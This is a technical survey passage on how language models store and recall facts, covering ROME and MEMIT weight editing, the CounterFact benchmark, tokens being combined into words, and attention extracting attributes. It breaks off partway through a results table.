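$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

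Changing the Space Needle's value from 3 to 7 requires an increase of 4. The product of (0, 1) and the key (1, 1) is 1, so Λ is 4 and the new matrix is (1, 2) + 4 × (0, 1) = (1, 6). This matrix returns 7 for the Space Needle and still returns 1 for the Eiffel Tower, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) are perpendicular.

A simpler update would leave out *C* and use the key itself as the row. Λ is then 4 divided by the key's squared length, or 4 / 2 = 2, and the new matrix is (1, 2) + 2 × (1, 1) = (3, 4).

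| Matrix | Output for Eiffel Tower | Output for Space Needle |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit, (1, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| After the update with *C*, (1, 6) | 1 | 7 |
| After the update without *C*, (3, 4) | 3 | 7 |

Both updates make the requested change, but the one without *C* also changes the output for the Eiffel Tower by half as much. Including *C* restricts the update to the part of the Space Needle's key that the Eiffel Tower's key lacks.

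This protection is exact only while there are few enough keys. If we add a third landmark with the key (0, 1), for which the original matrix gives 2, the Space Needle's key is the sum of the other two keys, so its output must always be the sum of their outputs. Raising that output by 4 therefore raises their sum by 4. The formula raises each of the other two outputs by 2, which is no better than leaving out *C*.

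The same thing happens in more dimensions. An old key keeps its output only if it is perpendicular to *C*⁻¹*k\**. If the old keys span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, and a zero update would leave the edited key's output unchanged too. The activation vectors in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, far fewer than the 100,000 samples used to estimate *C*, so ROME can't keep every stored output unchanged. It minimises the sum of the squared changes, which still allows noticeable changes to the outputs of a few keys that closely resemble the edited one.

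### Side effects on similar subjects

Meng and colleagues built a dataset, CounterFact, to test for damage of this kind. Each of its 21,919 records specifies an edit that replaces a true fact with a false one, such as moving the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The record also contains two rephrasings of the prompt and ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects with the same true answer, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, also in Ankara. Similar subjects have similar vectors, so a linear edit to one is most likely to affect the others. An older benchmark, zsRE, tests randomly chosen facts instead, and on that test all the editing methods scored about as well as the unedited model.

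The efficacy and paraphrase scores are the percentages of prompts for which the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The neighbourhood score is the percentage of neighbourhood prompts for which the true answer is still more probable. Meng and colleagues compared ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of one MLP layer, a version of this fine-tuning that limits how much each weight can change, and MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight changes. The scores are for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records.

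| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |

ROME's neighbourhood score is less than three points below the unedited model's 78.1. Fine-tuning inserts the fact just as reliably, but the model then gives the new answer for many neighbours too. Constrained fine-tuning affects fewer neighbours, but the edit often fails when the wording changes.

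These scores compare the probabilities of only two answers, so an edit can count as a success even when a third answer is more probable. Meng and colleagues therefore also examined longer texts generated by edited models. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 XL placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica, a detail the edit had not included. Fifteen volunteers compared texts for 50 edited facts. They chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as text from constrained fine-tuning, but found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

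### Why the last subject token gives the best edits

A layer applies the same matrix at every token position, so an edit to that matrix can take effect at any of them, whereas a hidden state belongs to a single position. ROME takes the key from one position and searches for the value there, but the finished edit takes effect wherever the activations resemble that key.

Meng and colleagues tried editing GPT-2 XL at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last subject token. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalised poorly, affected other subjects, or both. At the last subject token, scores for rephrased prompts and for neighbouring subjects both peaked in the middle layers, and the score for rephrased prompts was highest at layer 18. In the traces, the strongest window of MLP layers was centred on layer 17, so the two methods agree closely on average.

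The causal mask would produce some of this pattern no matter where the model normally looks up its facts. An edit keyed to "Space" would also affect prompts about the Space Station, and a key from "downtown" would change with the phrasing of the question. The key at the last subject token is specific to the name and changes relatively little between phrasings, so it is a good place to write a new fact about the Space Needle even if the model looked up the old one somewhere else.

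The sweep shows that later positions can use a fact that an MLP writes at the end of a name, because a vector optimised on one prompt also produces the new answer on other prompts.

Meng and colleagues also edited attention weights in layer 33, near the late site. The edited model gave the Eiffel Tower's new location when they used the original prompt, but called the tower a symbol of France when they asked what it was. They take this as evidence that late attention only copies out an answer that MLPs have already retrieved. But they edited attention by constrained fine-tuning, which also generalised poorly when they applied it to MLPs (the paraphrase score of 48.7 above). The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the poor generalisation came from editing attention or from using constrained fine-tuning.

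### One direction and one wording

ROME edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and that changing both takes two edits. An associative memory would behave this way, because the key for the Space Needle differs from any key that "Seattle" produces.

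Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this limitation in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They edited GPT-2 XL to make Rome the capital of Canada, and the edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", and it still named Ottawa as Canada's capital when the sentence began with Ottawa.

Niu and colleagues also tested synonyms. After an edit changed the model's answer for who should treat a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, the model still answered "dentist" for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". Across their datasets, ROME changed the answer to the original prompt in at least 96% of cases in GPT-2 XL and in all cases in LLaMA-2 7B. They report much lower scores for reversed prompts and synonyms in both models.

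They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and that these do not amount to knowledge. Whether a one-way association counts as knowledge is partly a matter of definition, and it can have a location either way. The synonym result is more relevant to what the last token of a span represents. If "toothache" and "tooth pain" had produced nearly the same key in the edited layer, changing one should have changed the other. In this example at least, the key seems to depend on the words as well as their meaning.

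### Many edits, and edits that share a subject

ROME inserts one fact at a time. When Meng and colleagues applied it repeatedly to GPT-J in their MEMIT paper, it worked well for ten edits but had begun to deteriorate by 32. After 10,000 edits, its efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores were all about 50, roughly what random choice between the two answers would give. ROME computes *C* once, before any editing, so later updates don't specifically protect facts that earlier ones inserted.

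MEMIT inserts all the facts together and spreads the change over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first finds a hidden state that would produce the new answer if placed at the last subject token in layer 8. It then edits the layers in order, starting from the lowest. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after each layer because every edit changes the inputs to the layers above.

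Within a layer, MEMIT replaces ROME's exact constraint with a compromise between old and new pairs. If *K* holds the new keys as its columns and *R* the gaps between the wanted and current outputs, the update is:

$$\Delta = R K^{T}\left(C_0 + K K^{T}\right)^{-1}$$

*C₀* represents the old keys, and an adjustable weight sets how strongly to protect them. The term *KK*ᵀ accounts for overlap among the new facts. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 for efficacy, 88.6 for paraphrases and 73.7 for neighbourhood. The unedited model's neighbourhood score was 83.5.

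Before editing, Meng and colleagues removed conflicting requests, which they define as two requests with the same subject and relation but different objects. This filter allows two requests about the same subject if their relations differ. But ROME and MEMIT both compute the key from random openings followed by the subject alone, so a request to change the Space Needle's city and one to change its architect have the same key, and a matrix can return only one output for each key.

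What should happen follows from the formulas. Suppose MEMIT receives both requests, with targets *m₁* and *m₂* for the same key *k*. The part of the error that concerns them is

$$\|\hat{W}k - m_1\|^2 + \|\hat{W}k - m_2\|^2,$$

which is smallest when *Ŵk* lies halfway between the two targets. MEMIT optimises each target separately, so the compromise contains about half of the change that each fact needs. In ROME, a later edit to the same subject replaces the MLP's entire output for that key. Nothing in its objective requires the new value to preserve the earlier edit.

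CounterFact seldom creates this situation, because its 21,919 records cover 20,391 different subjects. But even a single ROME edit can disturb other facts about its subject. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model sometimes described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The model uses the same vector at the end of a name whatever question follows, so changing it for one question can affect the answers to others.

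### Whether tracing predicts where to edit

The agreement between tracing and editing in GPT-2 XL is an agreement between averages. Hase and colleagues asked whether it holds for individual facts. For each of their 652 facts in GPT-J, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, restoring MLP outputs in windows of five layers, and ran a separate ROME edit at each of the nine. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

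$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best where tracing has the largest effect, as they should if the fact is stored there. They measured an edit's success by its rewrite score. In layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression predicting the rewrite score, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect increased this to only 94.8%.

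ROME was so successful in this experiment that there was little variation for tracing to predict. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the variance explained by layer is therefore probably the difference between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures of success, including scores for rephrased prompts and neighbouring subjects, and with editing methods for which layer explained far less of the variance.

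They also tested versions of the editing task that were closer to what tracing measures. They erased the true answer, strengthened it, or trained the model to give the answer it had produced from a noisy subject. In the version closest to tracing, they added noise to the subject and edited the model to give the true answer anyway. Fine-tuning in this version showed the strongest relationship between tracing results and editing success, but tracing explained only about 3% of the variance in success beyond what the choice of layer did.

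Their explanation is that an edit to one layer can override what other layers contribute. For example, a large enough addition in layer 5 could outweigh information about Seattle that enters in layer 16. They summarise this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find the idea surprising because rearranging a model's layers usually does serious damage. They leave it for others to test.

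This result is less damaging to the original hypothesis than it may seem, because Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. But they also treated successful edits as confirmation that the traced MLPs hold the facts, and that inference is hard to defend when edits succeed almost equally well at layers where tracing finds little.

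### Edits where nothing was stored

Niu and colleagues' work on grammar gives another reason to doubt the inference. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL write "The authors near the taxi drivers is" instead of "are". The error persisted when they replaced "taxi drivers" with "dancers", but sentences with "pilots" as the subject remained correct. If GPT-2 XL follows a general rule of agreement, it has no need for a separate entry about authors, and ROME added an exception for that subject rather than changing a stored association.

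Niu and colleagues also applied an older editing method, which looks for a few "knowledge neurons" behind each fact, to grammar in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They found one neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, which isn't grammatically plural but tends to occur with plural nouns. The edits changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. The neurons influence agreement, but the rest of the network usually determines the result.

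Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, using randomly chosen heads as a control. An earlier method used probes to choose 16 heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones, then added a fixed direction to those outputs. Wang and Veitch found that this improved the model's answers more than doing the same to 16 random heads, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special.

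They then replaced the fixed direction with an optimised edit, trained to favour truthful answers while changing only the selected heads. With this stronger method, random sets of heads often did as well as the chosen set, and about as well as tuning all the heads. They next optimised a separate edit for each of 24 randomly chosen heads. Editing any one of five of these heads was enough, and none of the five had a high probe score. So a successful edit to one head did not show that this head alone controls truthfulness. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers, not what it writes.

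The experiment involved neither facts nor MLPs, so it bears on ROME only by analogy. The two are similar in that ROME also optimises the vector it inserts. A vector optimised to produce "Paris" can succeed without resembling anything the model would normally compute at that point.

### Layer or token position

Hase and colleagues' objections concern layers. Their main analysis ignored token position, but they got the same result when they used only the tracing effect at the last subject token. They accept that tracing helped reveal the role of MLPs at that token, and that ROME works better there on average than at other tokens.

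Meng and colleagues ran ROME's optimisation at other tokens and got worse edits than at the last subject token. For position, this is something like the control that Wang and Veitch call for. The result differs from those for truthfulness, where random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and for layer, where many alternatives work. The reason for the last subject token's advantage is still uncertain, because that token would suit a new rule whether or not the model stores the original fact there.

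Hase and colleagues note in a footnote that a fact-by-fact comparison would give stronger evidence about position. Names whose last token does not determine the answer would be a good test. In the traces, "Windows" mattered most for the maker of Windows Media Player. If the model retrieves Microsoft at that word, an edit there should change the answer more readily than one at "Player", though it would probably also change the maker of other Windows products. If "Player" is still the better place to edit, the sweep mostly reflects where a new association is easiest to write and is weak evidence of where the model recalled the old one.

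## How the tokens of a word or name are combined

Before a model can recall anything about the Eiffel Tower, it has to combine the tokens "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower" into a representation of the landmark. Researchers call this step detokenization. Meng and colleagues suspected that detokenization explained why attention in early layers matters in GPT-J, but their experiments traced facts, so they could only guess how the tokens of a name are combined.

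*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "detokenization" to a 2022 study. Researchers in that study trained their own language model and found neurons in its early layers that responded to words such as "Libertarian", which takes up two tokens. According to Feucht and colleagues, other neurons in the model fired on the last tokens of famous people's names, compound words and commands in the typesetting language LaTeX. Such neurons depend on attention to bring them information from the earlier tokens.

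### Bringing the pieces to the last token

The number of layers needed to combine the tokens depends on how far back attention reaches. Suppose "Eiffel Tower" is split into "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". If each position read only from the one before it, "Tower" would receive "el" in the first layer, "iff" in the second and "E" in the third. Two layers are enough if the second can read from two positions back. After the first layer, "iff" holds the pair "E", "iff" and "Tower" holds the pair "el", "Tower", and the second layer joins them. If "Tower" could read from all three earlier positions at once, one layer could be enough.

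The model also has to represent token order, because a plain sum of token vectors would be the same for "boat house" and "house boat". Attention can transform the information it copies from the previous token, so that "the previous token is *boat*" points in a different direction from "the current token is *boat*".

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren et al., 2024) measured this attention in Llama2-7B, using 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia text. It compared how much the second token of each word attended to the first with how much single-token words attended to the token before them. In layers 1 and 2 (counting from 0), the second tokens attended significantly more to the preceding token than single-token words did. That attention then fell by up to about 90%, and from layer 3 to layer 17 it was lower than for single-token words. Words of three and four tokens showed a similar pattern.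 This result is consistent with the model combining a word's tokens in early layers but doesn't prove it, because attention weights show how much one position draws on another, not what information passes between them.

Before 2025, the evidence for detokenization came from experiments on selected inputs. Kamoda and colleagues instead calculated from the weights alone which tokens the first attention layer of GPT-2 tends to connect. They used the smallest version of the model, which has 12 attention heads per layer. With *e* for the token vector, *p* for the position vector and σ for the standard deviation of their sum, the score that a head gives to token *j* when the current token is *i* splits into six terms, of which three matter most here:

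$$s_{i,j} = \frac{e_i W e_j^{T}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{p_i W p_j^{T}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\,p_j^{T}}{\sigma_j} + \cdots$$

*W* and *b* come from the head's learned weights. Apart from the scaling by σ, the first term depends only on the two tokens, so Kamoda and colleagues could compute it for any current token against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. For "iens", the highest-scoring earlier token in head 7 was "sap", which gives "sapiens", and the second was "Al", which gives "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top five included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

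They then tested how well each head's scores picked out token pairs that are common in web text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88, but head 1 scored 0.40 because it gives high scores to earlier copies of the current token, which are little use for assembling "sapiens". The second and third terms depend on position, and together they give nearby tokens higher scores. When Kamoda and colleagues ran the model on real text, head 7 did attend mostly to the nearest tokens. Head 1 attended mostly to its own position, because the effect of identical tokens outweighed the effect of distance.

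GPT-2's weights contain a preference for tokens that are both close and likely to belong together, regardless of which prompts a researcher chooses. But the analysis covers only one layer of a small, old model, and it depends on GPT-2's learned position vectors and bias terms. Newer models such as Llama 3 encode position differently and leave out the biases. Kamoda and colleagues have not yet explained how the model avoids gathering neighbouring tokens when the current token is already a whole word.

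### Why a neuron may need to act as an AND

Attention can bring "ice" to "cream", but the model still has to respond to the pair. "Ice cream" is food, while "ice pack", "face cream" and "face pack" are not. If the model could only add up a contribution from each word, the scores for "food" would have to satisfy

$$s(\text{ice cream}) + s(\text{face pack}) = s(\text{ice pack}) + s(\text{face cream}),$$

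because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the other three scores are zero, the score for "ice cream" is zero too.

A neuron avoids this constraint through its nonlinear function. Let *x* be 1 if the previous token is "ice" and 0 otherwise, and let *y* be 1 if the current token is "cream". Gurnee and colleagues give a simple formula for such a neuron:

$$\text{activation} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$$

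ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the activation is 1 when both tokens are present and 0 otherwise. This is a logical AND. (The models in question use a smoother function called GELU, which behaves much like ReLU for this purpose.)

Any added noise can make the formula give a positive output for a single token, because one token alone already brings the sum to the threshold. ReLU(10*x* + 10*y* − 15) is safer because it gives 5 for the pair and still gives 0 for a single token if noise raises *x* + *y* by no more than 0.5. Good detectors should therefore have large input weights and strongly negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mostly in about the first quarter of the MLP layers in the Pythia models, which is where detokenization should happen.

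A model may not need an AND neuron to recognize "Barack Obama". "Barack" on its own nearly always refers to the former president, and "Obama" usually does, so the model could add up the information about him that each token contributes. "Michelle Obama" is an exception because the surname alone usually refers to Barack. Whether the model needs an AND neuron for a name depends on which other names share its tokens.

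With four tokens, it becomes harder to tell what a neuron detects. Let *x*₁ to *x*₄ stand for "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". Any of these formulas would look like an Eiffel Tower neuron on ordinary text:

| Neuron | When it fires |
|---|---|
| ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ − 3) | Only when all four tokens are present |
| ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₄ − 2) | When "E", "iff" and "Tower" are present, whatever replaces "el" |
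| ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ − 2) | Weakly for any three of the tokens, more strongly for all four |

Deleting "Eiffel" silences all three neurons, while deleting "Tower" silences the first two and only weakens the third, so neither test distinguishes the first two. Replacing only "el" would show whether a neuron uses that token. The third neuron still responds when part of the name is missing, which might help with misspellings, but it would also respond to some strings that merely resemble the name.

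### Neurons that respond to unrelated strings

Gurnee and colleagues used probes to look for neurons that respond to specific combinations of words. They tested 21 compounds, including "social security" and "prime factors", whose words mean something different apart. They compared texts containing each compound with texts containing only its first or only its second word, so a neuron could separate the two groups only by responding to the combination. For every compound, they found many individual neurons that separated the groups almost perfectly.

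In a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated strings. One neuron in Pythia 70M fired for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". When the researchers searched 10 billion tokens for the passages that activated it most, 16 of the top 20 contained German words beginning with "Schönhe". Those passages alone would not reveal most of what the neuron responds to, including the compound that led the researchers to it.

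A neuron like this cannot identify "prime factors" by itself, but a group of them can. Suppose three neurons respond to four strings as follows (the numbers are invented):

| String | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| prime factors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| ice cream | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Eiffel Tower | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every neuron responds to several strings, but only "social security" brings the sum above 2.5. 100 neurons can form 161,700 different groups of three, so in principle the model could give each of that many strings its own group. Noise and uneven activations would lower that number, but it would still far exceed the number of neurons. Researchers call it superposition when a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

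The code works because two different word pairs can't end at the same token. If "prime factors" and "Eiffel Tower" both occurred at one position, their activations would add up to 1, 1 and 1, and the model would process them as "social security". Gurnee and colleagues consider strings of tokens unusually well suited to superposition because two strings can't occur at the same position and each is either present or absent. Features that often occur together are harder to store in superposition.

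Researchers found three neurons in one layer that together distinguish the compound "social security". Each neuron responded more strongly to some other inputs, but the sum of the three activations separated the compound almost perfectly from every other token combination they had observed. The researchers also found that the 50 best neurons in a layer predicted compounds better than the 50 best random mixtures of neurons. So the model seems to represent a string in a few neurons rather than spread it evenly over the whole layer.

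The researchers chose the three neurons and did the addition themselves. The MLP's output matrix could compute the same sum, because it adds up weighted neuron activations, but only an intervention could show that the model uses this sum.

### Rebuilding split and misspelt words

Kaplan and colleagues looked for the result of this process, a representation of the whole word at its last token. They first tested whether hidden states differ between real words and nonwords. They made the nonwords from 10,000 multi-token English words by shuffling tokens between words while roughly preserving their positions, so "ing", for example, still came at the end. They then classified each test item as a word or nonword using the four most similar hidden states in the training set. In Llama2-7B, accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13.

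At the second-to-last token of words with three or more tokens, the same method reached only 61%. Kaplan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model recognises complete words and not just familiar token sequences. The comparison isn't quite even, because fewer tokens are available at the second-to-last position, which would also make a familiar sequence harder to detect there.

A stricter test is whether the hidden state identifies the particular word. Kaplan and colleagues took words that normally have a single token, such as "cats", and split each at random into two to five tokens, such as "ca" and "ts". They put the preceding 100 tokens of the original text in front of the split word. At each layer, they compared the hidden state at the last piece with the input vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary, and counted a success if the closest match was the original whole word.

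In another version, they introduced a spelling mistake by swapping two letters, deleting one or adding one. "Develpoment" is split into "de", "vel", "p" and "oment", and the correct match is still the single token "development".

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no input vector of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the hidden state from the last token into a new prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and checked whether it wrote out all the tokens of the original. These are the results for Llama2-7B:

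| Word | Test | Best layers | Success there | Success in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally one token, split at random | Closest input vector | Around 15 | Over 80% | 93.2% |
| Normally one token, misspelt | Closest input vector | Around 15 | About 40% | 66% |
| Normally several tokens | Repetition | 5 to 7 | 64% | 77.4% |

The sequence "ca" followed by "ts" was almost certainly rare in the model's training, because its tokenizer normally produces "cats". The model's success with this split suggests that early layers can map different token sequences to the same word. The preceding text may have helped by making the word predictable, but the results were only slightly worse without it. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B also showed similar trends.

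The first test requires a state to resemble an input vector more than any other token's vector does, while the second requires the model to be able to use the state as an input. The different peaks therefore don't mean that the model assembles long words ten layers sooner. Repeating a word also doesn't prove that its tokens have merged, because a vector that still stored "un", "h" and "appiness" separately might produce the same output. However, Feucht and colleagues found that information about the individual tokens fades quickly at the end of a word.

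### The part played by the MLPs

Kaplan and colleagues applied the closest-vector test to the MLP outputs in the misspelling experiment to see where the whole word comes from. For about 70% of the words (their introduction gives 85%), at least one MLP output matched the correct word, usually a few layers before the hidden state did.

They then split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", found the MLP outputs at "ing" that matched "eating", and set them to zero. This affected about 5% of layers, or one or two of the model's 32. The share of words they could recover from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs made almost no difference. Part of this drop is due to the method, because they used the same test to choose the outputs and to measure the effect of removing them.

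Kaplan and colleagues avoided that problem in a further experiment by measuring the model's answers. They split single-token country names in two and asked the model for each country's capital. It answered 95% of the questions correctly with intact names and 88% with split ones. Removing random MLP outputs lowered the score to 74%, and removing the ones that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. The model therefore uses these matching outputs when it answers. They could contribute information about the country as well as its identity, so the result doesn't show that the MLPs only assemble the name.

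Kaplan and colleagues also tried to replace multi-token words with single new tokens. They took a word's hidden state from the earliest layer at which the repetition test succeeded, converted it into input and output vectors, and briefly trained those vectors while keeping the rest of the model fixed. On Wikipedia text, Llama2-7B with the new tokens predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original model. Accuracy was 47.3% when they instead built the new vectors by averaging the word's token vectors. One vector from the end of a word can therefore replace the whole sequence with little loss of accuracy, and it contains information that the average lacks. The experiment included only words that had passed the repetition test.

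### Athletes' names

People's names are harder to combine than most words because many people share a first name or a surname. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, using about 1,500 athletes with two-token names. They isolated five early MLP layers, with around 50,000 neurons in total, that can turn the name into the sport.

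When the researchers fed these layers the sum of the vectors for the name's tokens, the layers produced the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. So for this task, attention has to do little more than add the first name's vectors to the surname's at the last token.

Adding up the token vectors is not enough to separate names that share their parts, so the model also needs its MLPs. Suppose Adam Reed and Ben Shaw play basketball, while Adam Shaw and Ben Reed play baseball. The vectors for the two basketball players add up to the same total as those for the two baseball players, so a linear probe must give both pairs the same total score. If the probe scored both basketball players above some threshold and both baseball players below it, those total scores would differ. No linear probe can therefore sort all four correctly, and neither can a single neuron with a threshold. The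 MLPs could instead use one AND neuron per name, or several overlapping ones.

Researchers still largely don't know which of these the five layers do. Nanda and colleagues ruled out some simple hypotheses but say they mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. Combining a name's tokens and recalling a fact about it may not be separate steps, which complicates the question. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron that detects "Eiffel Tower" could also add "is in Paris" to the hidden state, in which case the model wouldn't need an earlier layer that represents only the landmark's identity.

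### Rare and invented names

Kaplan and colleagues could not recover 22.6% of multi-token words from any layer of Llama2-7B. They suggest that the model may have no stored representation of these words. Their classifier's errors support this, since the real words it mistook for nonsense were often rare or complex, such as "Unitarianism". But a failed repetition test is weak evidence about any single word, because the model may have combined the word's tokens into a vector that later layers can use, even if it doesn't work when researchers insert it at the start of another prompt.

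The classifier also labeled some invented words as real, including "quadruropic" and "nonwith", perhaps because they contain familiar parts. Attention probably works much the same way on the tokens of an invented name as on any others, since GPT-2's tendency to attend to nearby, related tokens is in its weights. The model may have no neurons that respond to the particular combination, but neurons for familiar parts can still fire, so the representation at the last token of a fictional town's name might indicate a town in England without identifying which one.

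There is little direct evidence on such names. Feucht and colleagues studied only entities that the models knew, and they list people who are not famous and fictional towns as cases still to test. Even if a model never combines the tokens of an invented name, later positions can read them separately through attention, which may be enough to repeat the name or to use information about it from the surrounding text.

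## How an attribute is looked up and reaches the answer

Once a model has combined the tokens of "Space Needle" at "le", it still has to retrieve "Seattle" and get it to the last prompt token, three positions later. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes this process in three steps. First, in a step the paper calls subject enrichment, early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at its last token, whatever the prompt asks. Information about the relation then reaches the last prompt token. Finally, attention there extracts the requested attribute from the subject's hidden state.

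They tested this account on GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts, all of which the model completes correctly.

### Blocking attention to the subject

Causal tracing shows which hidden states are enough to restore an answer. Geva and colleagues studied when information moves by using attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another. If "downtown" cannot attend to "le" in some layer, it receives nothing directly from "le" in that layer.

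With *s* for the score that a head gives to position *c* when it computes position *r*, the attention weight is

$$A_{r,c} = \frac{e^{s_{r,c} + M_{r,c}}}{\sum_{j \le r} e^{s_{r,j} + M_{r,j}}}$$

*M* is normally zero for every position up to *r*. A knockout sets one entry to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight for that position zero and increases the others, because the weights must sum to one. For example, if a head divides its attention 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over three tokens, blocking the first changes the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

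Information blocked at one layer can still get through at the next, so the researchers blocked it across nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking information from the subject's tokens to the last prompt token lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking information from the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject, and this order held even for prompts that mention the relation first.

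Some of the damage is unrelated to facts, because hiding the first token in the text disrupts both models, whatever that token is. When that token was left visible, hiding the subject caused a drop of at most 40%, though the peaks remained.

The most useful test of which token position matters hid all but one of the subject's tokens. GPT-2 XL usually still gave the answer if the last subject token stayed visible. If only an earlier subject token stayed visible, the answer's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. Because this experiment starts from a clean run, it comes closer than causal tracing to showing that the model needs the last subject token. But it can't show whether the model gets "Seattle" from that token or only the tower's identity.

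### What accumulates at the end of the name

To see what the last subject token contains, Geva and colleagues passed its hidden state through the model's output layer, as if the model were about to predict a token from it. They then looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these include "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". For the quarterback Joe Montana in layer 22 of GPT-J, they include "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

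The researchers turned this observation into a measure, the attributes rate. For each subject they retrieved up to 100 paragraphs from Wikipedia and removed common words and short fragments. This left a set *A* of about 1,100 tokens on average. If *T* is the set of 50 top tokens from the hidden state, then

$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T \cap A|}{50}$$

At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was far lower in the same layers at the first subject token, the token after the name and the last prompt token. Fifty tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary would give a rate of about 2%. The average of the name's input vectors gave 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the related words appear only as the model processes the name.

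MLPs seem to add most of the attributes. The researchers set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in ten consecutive layers and measured the attribute rate in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing the early MLPs lowered the rate by about 88%, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. This pattern may not hold for every model. Choe and colleagues used a similar count on newer models and found that early attention mattered a good deal in the Qwen family.

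The attributes rate measures association, not knowledge of particular facts. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A model could score well by representing only "Southeast Asian politics". Geva and colleagues also caution that reading an intermediate layer through the output layer is an approximation, and a worse one in early layers. So the measure shows that the model collects a lot of relevant information at the end of a name, but not that this information includes any given answer.

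### How attention extracts the answer

If attention delivers the answer, the vector it adds at the last prompt token should favour that answer over every other token. When this happens in a layer, Geva and colleagues call it an extraction event. They found at least one such event for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. MLP outputs at the same position favoured the answer for only 31.3% and 41% of prompts, respectively. Lu and colleagues found useful expert outputs at the last prompt token of Qwen3-30B-A3B, so MLPs can contribute at this position in newer models too.

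The researchers then combined this measurement with attention knockout. The figures are the percentages of prompts with at least one extraction event by attention.

| Hidden from the last prompt token | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
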